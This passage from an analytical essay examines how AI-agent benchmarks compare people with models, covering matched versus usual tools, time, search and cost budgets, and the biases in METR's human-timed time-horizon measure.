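After one search, people had correctly answered about 50% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro about 12%. Gemini needed about nine steps to catch up. The team concludes that agents make up for weak planning with brute-force search. But the first query found the right document about 80% of the time for people and 70% for Gemini, a much smaller gap than the one in accuracy. So Gemini often kept going after its first search had found the right document. In some cases it probably needed a nearby page that a person could have reached with a click, and in others it may have been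 checking an answer it already had.

When the first query missed, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found the document more than 90% of the time, about as often as people did. The much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano did so only 12% of the time. It barely reworded its queries, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries the most.

The team also measured how accuracy varies with effort. They sorted each solver's questions from fewest steps to most and tracked how far the running count of correct answers was above or below the count expected from the solver's average accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of this difference minus the lowest. It was 14.6 for people, 25.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 73.2 for GPT-5 Mini. With 500 questions and 82% accuracy, chance alone would produce about 11, so people were almost as reliable after many searches as after few. GPT-5 Mini spent many of its steps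 on questions it got wrong. Some of this is unavoidable, since hard questions take more steps and are more likely to be answered wrongly.

People and Gemini tied overall but differed on many individual questions. People alone solved 54 questions and Gemini alone solved 53. People failed 86 in all, so both solved about 360 and both failed about 33. If difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for Gemini, both would solve about 342 and both would fail about 15. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

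The team takes this as evidence that people and agents have different competencies, but carelessness could explain part of the disagreement. If a person misreads a question they would normally get right, that counts as a disagreement with the model, though the same person might answer differently on a second attempt. If a second person answered each question, the results would show how much people agree with one another, which is the natural standard for judging a kappa of 0.24.

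### Separating finding from reading

When people received the right pages, their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 99.4%. The MADQA paper attributes this 17-point gap to the difficulty of retrieval, but its own error analysis suggests that retrieval accounts for less than half of it. People failed to find the right document on 2.2% of the questions, and found the document but not the right page on 4.6%. On another 9.4%, they cited at least one correct page but still answered wrongly. For example, one person was asked which trousers a workplace prohibited and listed the permitted ones.

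Supplying the pages prevented nearly all of these mistakes too. People may read more carefully when they don't also have to search. They can also see from the supplied pages how much evidence to use, which helps those who would otherwise stop after the first relevant page. The gap therefore includes all the mistakes that come from having to search, even those caused by lapses of attention, so it overstates how often people failed to find the evidence.

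*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, uses the same approach on a much larger collection. Its 133 questions concern nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, which contain 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Three annotators answered 30 questions, once with the whole collection and once with the right pages supplied. Mistakes in the second condition must come from reading, calculation, or faults in the questions. This design works best if each person sees a question in only one condition, because someone who has already searched for the answer will remember some of what they found.

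The benchmark also shows how much a model's score depends on its access to the material. Leading models answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. When given the bulletins, agents averaged 34.1%. Converting the documents into a structured format with Databricks' software raised scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, which would take a score of 34% to about 40%. The questions stayed the same, so the gain came from the change in file format. People can see which number belongs to which column of a scanned table without such software, so comparing people and models on the original scans would put the models at a disadvantage.

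### What a count of queries leaves out

In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Huawei compared people and models on WebPuzzle, a set of 275 Chinese-language test questions that require web searches. One of the models was DeepDiver, a small model with seven billion parameters that the researchers had trained to search more when a question is difficult. Five people who had not worked on the test set each answered five questions.

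| Solver | Accuracy on 25 questions | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 6.2 |
| DeepDiver | 40.0% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7% | 7.4 |

People solved 11 of the 25 questions, and DeepDiver's score is equivalent to solving 10. With so few questions, the Wilson interval for the human solve rate runs from 27% to 63%. Every model score in the table falls within that interval except DeepSeek-R1's, which is almost exactly at the lower limit.

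The difference in queries is also hard to interpret. People chose pages from a list of results and opened an average of 9.3 per question, or about 1.5 per query. DeepDiver received only the top two results for each query, so it might have needed a new query to see a result that a person could find further down the same list. Its 10.7 queries could have returned up to 21 results, more than twice the number of pages that people opened. Shi and colleagues report neither a time limit for people nor how long they took. Making fewer queries and opening fewer pages doesn't establish that people searched more efficiently, because they may have rejected dozens of results by reading the titles.

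### When people can use AI too

Some human studies let participants use AI because many people now use it at work. The human score then measures what a person and a model achieve together.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build AI agents for businesses. The builder questions a simulated business user, explores the company's systems and writes an agent, which the benchmark tests on new cases. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours and the option of using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared these people's results with the average of three successful builds by Opus 4.8 working alone in AppSci-Agent, the benchmark's own harness.

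| Task for the finished agent | Two people, each with AI | Average of the two | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
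| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, people with AI scored 0.58 and Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.54. Almost all of the difference comes from the invoice task, and without it both averages are 0.51. The standard deviation of the model's three invoice scores was 0.38, which suggests that one build did very badly.

Srivastava and colleagues observe that the model trails the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks. It does so on six of the seven, but this compares the better human attempt with the model's average over three attempts. People questioned the business user more thoroughly, obtaining 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. They also had more time to do it. The model's median build took 13 minutes of its three-hour limit.

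The harness may account for part of the human lead on compliance. In AppSci-Agent, one copy of the model plans the work and passes written instructions to another copy that writes the code. In several builds, the instructions left out the name of the field containing the attached document. One of the resulting agents never read the contract it was supposed to review, yet scored 0.37. None of the builds in Claude Code, the harness that people used, had this fault. The benchmark's main measure takes the lowest score from three builds on each test case. On that measure, Opus 4.8 with instructions to test and improve its work scored 17% on compliance in AppSci-Agent and 53% in Claude Code. To find out what people added, the researchers would have to compare people's results with those of Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code.

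Across tasks, human and model scores have a correlation of about 0.81. If Opus 4.8 wrote much of the code in both conditions, its weaknesses would lower both scores on the same tasks. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that unaided people and models find the same tasks hard.

A larger study shows that people with AI can do worse than AI alone. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) gave 246 people 20 problems each and five hours to solve them, with any tools they liked, including language models. The benchmark's 820 problems require reasoning with everyday knowledge. One presents a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, although the US introduced ZIP codes only in 1963. Models answer in a single turn, so this isn't an agentic benchmark, but the human study raises the same questions of interpretation.

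GIM reports ability on a logit scale, on which the models span about three units. An ability of 0 means an expected score of 50% on a problem with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The 195 participants whose results the researchers kept averaged 0.13, or about 53% on such a problem. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, reached 0.17 on its own at a medium thinking setting. Participants could have raised their average by copying a leading model's answers. Patel and colleagues think 15 minutes per problem was too short for most people to consult a model, check its answer and edit it.

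The best 15 participants reached 1.73, above every model working alone. Since the researchers chose these participants by their scores on the same problems, some of that result is luck. If all 195 participants were equally able and each person's estimate had a standard error of 0.4 (an illustrative figure), the best 15 would average about 0.9. Luck would then explain only about half of their lead over the average participant, so some people probably do add something. Testing the same 15 on a second set of problems would show how much. Patel and colleagues also point out that their study can't distinguish people who supply reasoning that the models lack from people who are good at choosing among the models' answers.

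Scores that people get with AI help also go out of date as the AI improves. If new participants attempted the AppSci-Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, their scores would probably rise even if neither the tasks nor people's abilities had changed. A study of people working without AI can remain a fixed reference point for years if the material it covers stays available.

### Choosing between matched and usual tools

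Giving people and models the same tools is the better way to judge which of them finds a task harder. When the tools differ, the resulting error can be larger than the difference in skill, as it was for GPT-5 on MADQA. Using a fixed document collection and search engine also lets researchers compare new models with the same human results later, which is much harder on the live web.

But a shared tool can still favour one side. Most people seldom search scanned documents with a keyword engine, and might do better with software they know. Models also work better with some tools than others. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that developers tune models to the tools in their own harnesses, which may be one reason Opus 4.8 did better in Claude Code. A result with matched tools therefore measures skill with those tools, and can change if the researchers choose different ones.

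Letting people and agents use their usual tools is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give a job to an agent. An employee can open several documents at once, ask a colleague and, increasingly, use AI. A company wouldn't give its agent a poor search engine just to make a comparison fair. The BrowseComp-style studies fall between the two approaches because participants had their usual browser but no AI assistants, and working without AI is increasingly unusual.

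Researchers who want to answer both questions need several conditions, and each comparison between them measures something different:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| People and a model with the same tools | Skill with those tools |
| The same model with matched and usual tools | What the model gains from its usual tools |
| Unaided people with matched and usual tools | What people gain from their usual tools |
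| A person using a model, and the same model alone in the same harness | What the person adds |

Model runs usually cost less than human work, and adding a second group of people can also be practical when tasks are short. People needed about 28 hours to answer all 500 MADQA questions with keyword search. A second group using their usual document software would need about 28 more at the same pace. For 500 questions that take up to two hours each, each group would need up to 1,000 hours, so benchmark makers would have to use a smaller sample.

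## Experiments that change the time or search budget

Even when people and models have the same tools, their scores depend on how long they can use them. Several benchmark makers have measured this by retesting with different limits, but most retested only models, so there is less evidence about people.

### People with twelve minutes

*VeriWeb* (2025), from the VeriGUI Team, is a set of 302 web research tasks whose answers have an average of 5.7 parts. One task asks for the earliest known warship to sink on its maiden voyage, the years it sank and was salvaged, its location, the museum that displays it and the name of an anchor-related object there. The team treats human performance as close to 100% because people produced all the answers, in sessions of one to two hours.

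This is an assumption, since nobody new attempted the tasks with that much time. The annotators also had help that ordinary participants wouldn't have, including a list of subtasks to follow and reviewers who sent faulty work back. Some mistakes still remain. The worked steps for the warship task give 1906 as the year the Lusitania sank, but it was launched that year and sank in 1915. The final answer, the Vasa, doesn't depend on this date.

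The team tested five new participants on 50 tasks under a much shorter limit of 12 minutes per task, roughly as long as the deep research and browser agents took. It had already sorted the tasks into five levels by how well agents did on them, and it drew ten from each. At least one agent had fully solved each Level 1 task, and no agent had made any progress on the Level 5 tasks when the team set the levels. No participant fully completed a task, so the team compared completion rates, the share of an answer's parts that were correct.

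| Solver | Time per task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 12 minutes | 47% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | about 12 minutes | 93% | 47% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3, deep research | about 12 minutes | 75% | 63% | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with a search tool | about 4 minutes | 80% | 58% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | about 40 minutes | 69% | 62% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
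| GPT-5 with a browser | about 10 minutes | 34% | 35% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

People averaged 22% over the five levels. Of the 20 agents from 2025 in the comparison, nine did better, ten did worse and one tied. People given only 12 minutes therefore ranked in the middle of the field on the same kind of task where people supposedly score near 100%.

The annotators' recorded solutions averaged 272.5 mouse and keyboard actions, so a person would have to perform one every 2.6 seconds to finish in 12 minutes. The recording rules added some of these actions, for example by requiring annotators to highlight evidence and forbidding them to search for words within a page, but the limit still left participants little time to read.

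The agents' scores fall from Level 1 to Level 5 because their results defined the levels. People's scores didn't have to follow the same order, but they also fell, from 47% to 1%, so the tasks here that were hard for the agents were also hard for people under a time limit. With ten tasks per level, the individual rates are rough, but the overall trend is too steep to be chance.

### Who leads at each limit

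RE-Bench, an early study from 2024, scored human experts and AI agents on machine-learning research tasks at several total time budgets. Agents scored higher on the shortest budget and humans on the longest, which showed that the choice of budget could determine which group scored higher. The agents are two years old, so the result doesn't show who would lead today.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming contests where entrants keep submitting better solutions to the same problem. Agents made their largest gains early and then levelled off. In one contest, people kept improving for days, and the ten best contestants eventually overtook both agents. The study measures agents' budgets in tokens and people's in contest time, so it can't show who would do better with equal resources. If the ten best are those who finished highest, the comparison also favours people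 whose late work improved their results.

*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed curves, though it tested only AI agents. The agents write code to control a simulated robot in 90 puzzles, such as separating two hooked pieces or passing a rope through a row of holes. In the Privileged setting, an agent can read the exact state of the simulation and restart it. In the Standard setting, it has cameras and other sensors and gets one attempt. Each agent had 270 runs per setting, nearly all with a limit of 190 minutes. The table shows the share of runs solved by a given time.

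| Minutes | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra, Standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.1% | 13.0% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 46.3% | 39.3% | 34.4% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| 90 | 59.3% | 62.6% | 55.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% |
| 120 | 68.2% | 74.1% | 65.9% | 57.0% | 29.3% |
| 150 | 78.9% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| 190 | 85.6% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 42.6% |

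In the Privileged setting, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 7 points at one hour, trails it by 6 at two hours and leads by 5 at the full limit. The measured curves therefore cross, but each gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain the changes of lead.

The shapes of the curves are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 solved almost nothing new after 150 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra was still improving at the end. The flat end of the Opus curve may reflect a tendency to stop early rather than a limit of ability. Across both settings, Opus gave up in 86% of its failed runs, usually because it judged that time was running out, and used its whole budget in fewer than 2%. GPT-6 Astra used its whole budget in 82% of its failed runs.

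In the Standard setting, GPT-6 Astra's score shows no sign of levelling off with more time. Doubling the time from 15 to 30 minutes added 4.4 points, doubling it to one hour added another 9.7, and doubling it to two hours added another 12.6. Its final score, 42.6% at about three hours, would probably have been higher with a longer limit.

Curves also allow settings to be compared by the time needed to reach a given solve rate. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.6% after about 56 minutes with full information about the simulation, but needed 190 minutes in the Standard setting, with cameras and a single attempt. The final scores alone, 85.6% and 42.6%, show that the Standard setting is harder but not how much longer the model takes.

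### How a stated limit changes the work

Wang and colleagues ran every RoboARC attempt under the full time limit and recorded when it succeeded. This takes less compute than running separate attempts at each limit, but the agents could see how much time they had left and paced themselves to fit it. An agent with a real limit of one hour might skip some checks and solve more than the 46.3% solved within an hour under the full limit.

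The success rate at a given time limit also depends on when a success is counted. In the Privileged setting, the researchers used the time when the agent last saved its solution, although many agents had a working version earlier. Using the time of the first recorded success instead raises GPT-6 Astra's rate from 46.3% to 51.1% at one hour and from 68.2% to 72.2% at two hours.

The alternative is to run the agents separately under each limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, does this for several fractions of its full limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but the Claude models gained more as the limit grew. To isolate how the stated limit affects the way an agent works, *OWE-Bench* also varies the limit stated to Claude Opus 5.5 while keeping the task and tools fixed. It concludes that the stated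 limit is part of the test conditions and affects more than when a run ends.

More time doesn't always produce a better result. On an aircraft design task in OWE-Bench, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. But two shorter runs didn't beat one longer run on any task. A total time budget is therefore incomplete unless the benchmark maker also specifies how many attempts share it.

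A short time limit can leave no time for a whole stage of the work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The extra time mainly made the difficulty of its tasks more suitable, because an agent has to run the other model on a draft to learn how hard it is, and then revise it. The longer limit also changed which of the three groups of tasks gave Kimi K3 its best score, so testing only at 45 minutes would have given the wrong idea of its strengths with more time.

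*TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data science competitions, uses limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes because it treats producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step as different abilities. A run that is still going after a short grace period counts as a timeout, even if the agent has already saved an answer. RoboARC grades whatever exists when time runs out, so the same time limit is less demanding there.

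### When a bigger budget changes little

K-BrowseComp's limit of ten search calls is the default setting of the software that Lee and colleagues used. To test whether the limit lowered scores, they gave two models 20 calls on a fixed sample of 100 questions, 80 hand-written and 20 synthetic. Separately, they kept the limit at ten and replaced Perplexity's search service with Exa.

| Model | Perplexity, 10 calls | Perplexity, 20 calls | Exa, 10 calls |
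|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 28% | 17% |
| K-EXAONE | 12% | 16% | 15% |

Doubling the number of search calls changed the scores by −1 and +4 points, and switching search services changed them by −12 and +3. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither the number of searches nor the choice of service predicts success well, and that a model's ability to keep track of candidates and conditions as it searches matters more.

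The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit from more calls. Even if K-EXAONE solved four more questions and lost none, a split of 4 to 0 would occur by chance one time in eight. The experiment may also have left out the models that the limit restricted most. In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.80 calls on the hand-written questions it failed, so it must have used all ten on at least 80% of them. Gemma averaged 8.10 on its failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might gain more from 20 calls, but nobody tested it with that many.

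Most models in K-BrowseComp made more calls when they failed than when they succeeded. As in MADQA, this may be because harder questions take more searches. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has a similar problem in its comparison of 135 research submissions from nine agents. Its slowest agent, with a median of 19.5 hours, was among the lowest scorers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did best with a median of 2.9 hours. Most of this pattern comes from differences between the agents. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to vary the budget for the same agent on the same tasks.

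Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, came close to this by asking three agents to work for set periods on 222 tasks. The longest period requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Each agent scored the same at both periods on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher at the longest on only 23% to 25%. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long when asked for the longest period as when asked for the shortest. Its score rose on 23% of the tasks and, by subtraction, fell on about 13%. The agents ran only once per request, so some of these rises and falls are due to chance.

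Agents don't always use the extra time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work 16 times as long, it worked only 1.9 times as long. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. But more time can greatly improve the score on a particular task. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

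Agents can also use up their budget without making progress. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents predict outcomes such as which scientific papers would be cited most, with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Most models improved as the limit rose. The Claude models gained the most, and the GPT models levelled off earlier. Of the 1,759 runs examined, 504 (28.7%) ended at the message limit. A model used to classify these runs labelled more than half as stuck in loops. A few more messages would probably not have helped the looping runs, but might have helped some of the others.

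More time can raise or lower an agent's score depending on what information the agent has. In one case study in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents estimate redshifts, and a score of zero means doing no better than always guessing the average. When agents had the least information, a longer time budget lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, which is consistent with agents going further down a wrong path. When they also had a description of the task's interface, more time raised the mean score from −0.61 to −0.38. When they had the full protocol, more time made no difference because every run already matched the reference score.

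### Why minutes, searches, tokens and money don't convert

Budgets for people and models often use different units, which have no fixed exchange rate for several reasons.

An agent's elapsed time includes waiting for a company's servers, so a faster service lets the same model do more work in an hour. It can also include carrying out a robot's movements, which took 40% to 47% of the agents' time on four RoboARC tasks in the Standard setting. Running several copies of a model in parallel multiplies the work done without adding time. A person can't be copied this way, and how much someone can read in an hour changes little from year to year.

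Search calls are not uniform either. Gemma's 12-point drop came from switching to a different search service while keeping the limit of ten calls. One service may return short extracts and another whole pages.

Tokens measure a model's work more directly, but not all software counts them the same way. Wang and colleagues limited most RoboARC agents to 100 million input tokens per run. They gave Kimi 3.1 Pro 500 million because its software counts stored text again with every request, so the same limit would have been stricter for Kimi. A token limit has no clear meaning for human attempts.

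A budget can also be set in money for both people and models, but prices vary widely. At list prices, the 666 AgentTime runs with a requested duration cost about $3,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $12,000 for GPT-6 Astra, or $4.50 and $18 per run. VeriWeb's participants cost $20 for each 12-minute attempt, equivalent to $100 an hour, while LiveBrowseComp's annotators earned $9.60 an hour. The price of one GPT-6 Astra run would buy 11 minutes of human work at VeriWeb's rate or almost two hours at LiveBrowseComp's, so a benchmark maker who equalised spending could justify either time limit.

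### Choosing a limit

The easiest way to set a budget is to follow convention, as K-BrowseComp did with its ten searches and EvoBrowseComp with its two hours. This makes results easier to compare with earlier work if the tasks are similar. But a limit that suited one benchmark may be too low for another, and a software default may not have been chosen carefully.

Another option is to give people about as long as agents take. VeriWeb did this, as did *CO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of optimisation problems with a 30-minute budget. Its authors acted as the human experts and spent about as long on the problems as the agents did, using any tools they wanted, including AI. This method shows who gets further in the same time, but it makes the human result depend on the speed of current agents. If next year's agents need six minutes instead of 12, the same people will score lower on the same tasks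 under a new matched limit. The limit also depends on which agent is matched. VeriWeb's agents took from 4 to 40 minutes, so matching the slowest would have given people more than three times as long.

A cost limit suits an employer who is deciding whether to pay a person or an agent. The benchmark maker has to state the wage, the model prices and the date, and the comparison needs updating when the wage or prices change. The comparison should also include the cost of checking answers, which may differ between people and agents.

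A limit set where the solve curve flattens is better for measuring what people and models can do when time is not the main obstacle. The benchmark maker can find this point by running a pilot with a very long limit and checking when extra time starts to add few correct answers. The point may differ between people and models, and also between individual models. In RoboARC's Privileged setting, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.7 points between 150 and 180 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra gained 5.5.

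The success rate can level off before reaching its maximum, and a pilot has to be large enough to detect late successes. If none of 30 attempts succeeds in the third hour, the Wilson interval for the share that would succeed in that hour still extends to 11%.

A small change in the time limit can alter a ranking. In RoboARC's Standard setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 79 runs after 180 minutes and Gemini 4 Argon had solved 76. When the test ended at 190 minutes, Gemini led by 83 to 79. Both differences are well within chance, but a leaderboard based on a single limit would show only one of the two rankings.

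A benchmark maker who reports solve rates at several time limits doesn't have to justify choosing just one. If people can work for up to four hours and the time of each correct answer is recorded, an employer who needs quick answers can use the solve rate at 30 minutes, and a researcher interested in ability can use the rate at four hours. If the ranking of people and models changes between those times, readers can see roughly when. A second group with an actual 30-minute limit would show whether people work differently when they know they have little time, and 60 such attempts would take at most 30 hours in total.

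## Human completion time as a scale of difficulty

Benchmark makers can also use the time people take to complete each task to rate its difficulty. A task that takes skilled people eight hours counts as harder than one that takes them ten minutes, and a model's score is the length of task it can complete. People and models don't need to have the same deadline. The best-known use of this design is METR's time horizon, a measure of AI progress.

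### From timed attempts to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Software scores every task automatically. The method has four steps:

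1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the researchers record how long each attempt takes.
2. For each task, the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times. This is the task's human time, t.
3. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and each run counts as a success or a failure.
4. The researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

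The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. One very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' results better. The curve in the last step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, because the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h/t)^β.

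Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two tasks. Three people finish the first in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, so its human time is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45, or 30 minutes. Three people finish the second in 60, 120 and 240 minutes, which gives 120 minutes. An agent solves the first task in six of eight runs and the second in two of eight, so its odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. The curve must give even odds midway between the two tasks on a logarithmic scale:

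h = √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.

Solving (60/30)^β = 3 gives a slope of β = 1.58. The agent's 80% horizon, where its odds of success are 4 to 1, is 60 / 4^(1/1.58), or 25 minutes.

The researchers use the curve that best fits the results on all 170 tasks, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A single solve rate on hard tasks couldn't have shown progress over that range, because the early models would all have scored zero.

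A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

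### How many timings support the ratings

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the 66 tasks that take less than a minute, but in 286 of 558 (51%) on the longer tasks. An appendix to the paper lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would be 62%. Either way, a large share of the attempts on longer tasks failed and so contributed nothing to the ratings.

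Kwa and colleagues had no valid timing for 21 tasks, so they estimated the human time from staff test runs and similar tasks. Seven more tasks came from RE-Bench, where people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The researchers rated each of these at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

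The remaining tasks averaged between three and four successful attempts each. People's times vary a lot, so a rating based on so few attempts is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if every task's time were off in the same direction by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Even with four successes, a task's geometric mean would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 (the square root of 2.3). Independent errors partly cancel across tasks, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

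The small number of tasks at each length adds to the uncertainty. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original collection has only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of METR's researchers adds that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If the estimated completion times for those tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

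An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor has little effect on the trend. The formula depends only on the ratio h/t, so if every task takes people twice as long as its rating, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time of the trend stays the same. Errors that affect short and long tasks differently distort the trend more.

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that annotators had sorted by expected completion time, they underestimated how long the shortest problems would take. They assumed 3.9 minutes for problems in the "under 15 minutes" group, but four of these took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two problems in the "one to four hours" group took contractors between two and three hours each, close to the assumed two hours. The annotators had imagined an engineer who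 already knew the code, and that knowledge saves a larger share of the total time on a quick fix than on a long one.

Contractors took about eight times as long as the shorter ratings, while the longer ratings were about right, so weaker models looked worse than they should have. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1's horizon was 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. This made progress look faster on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The size of the error is uncertain because only six problems were timed, but it is a reason for benchmark makers to time at least a few tasks at each length before relying on estimates.

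### Leaving out people who failed

Suppose a fourth person had tried the two-hour task in the worked example and given up after six hours. Under METR's rule, this attempt doesn't count, so the rating stays at 120 minutes. A survival model that assumes lognormal times would treat the attempt as a completion time of more than six hours and put the median at about 180 minutes. With that rating, the agent's horizon would rise from 60 minutes to √(30 × 180), or about 73 minutes, even though its runs haven't changed.

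Dropping failed human attempts makes models look weaker because it underestimates how long tasks take people. The bias is largest for long tasks, on which people often failed more than half the time. If everyone stops by eight hours, the successful times can't average more than eight hours, even if most people would need 20.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping failures. They would have needed far more attempts than they could collect to estimate how the chance of success rises with time on each task. They also wanted to exclude failures that had nothing to do with how a model would perform. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also made it worthwhile to guess quickly or move on to another task.

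The argument about expertise is good, because human time is supposed to be the time a competent person needs, and an attempt by someone who has never used the required software provides little evidence of that. Interruptions are a weaker reason, because survival analysis can handle them. The researchers also acknowledge that the bias matters most where people failed for reasons that affect models too, such as having to guess.

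One METR researcher accepts that survival analysis would lengthen the task times, and estimates that using the ordinary average of successful times would also raise them by about 25%. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The increase would probably be smaller if METR could remove only the failures due to lack of expertise. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so the treatment of failures matters much more for measuring what a particular model can do than for following the trend.

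Another possible bias, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test for, is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then have shorter times than average participants would produce, which would compress the long end of the scale and could also change the doubling time.

### A human time horizon of an hour and a half

The same method can give people a time horizon. The researchers plot the participants' success rate against the tasks' human times and find where it crosses 50%. This gave a human horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and a person with eight hours should solve about half of the tasks for which the median time is eight hours.

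On this comparison, o3's horizon of 110 minutes already exceeded that of METR's participants. Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly and consider the human figure artificially low, because many participants failed for reasons related to how METR paid them.

The gap between eight hours and 1.5 hours arises largely because failed attempts count towards the human success rate but not towards a task's length. If ten people each have a full working day to try a task and only two succeed, both in about two hours, METR rates it as a two-hour task despite the 20% success rate. Participants succeeded less than half the time on tasks that METR rates at two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore does better on those tasks than METR's participants did, although the name suggests that it only matches what a person does in two hours.

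A benchmark maker can avoid this confusion by publishing each task's human success rate next to its human completion time. Readers could then distinguish a two-hour task that nearly everyone finishes from one that most people fail.

### Contractors and maintainers

Human completion time also depends on how well people know the particular job. Kwa and colleagues took five problems from the code they used for their own analysis and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the code's maintainers took to fix the problems, then gave some of the problems to contractors who had never seen the code. Maintainers reviewed the results as they would a colleague's work.

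| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's fix acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
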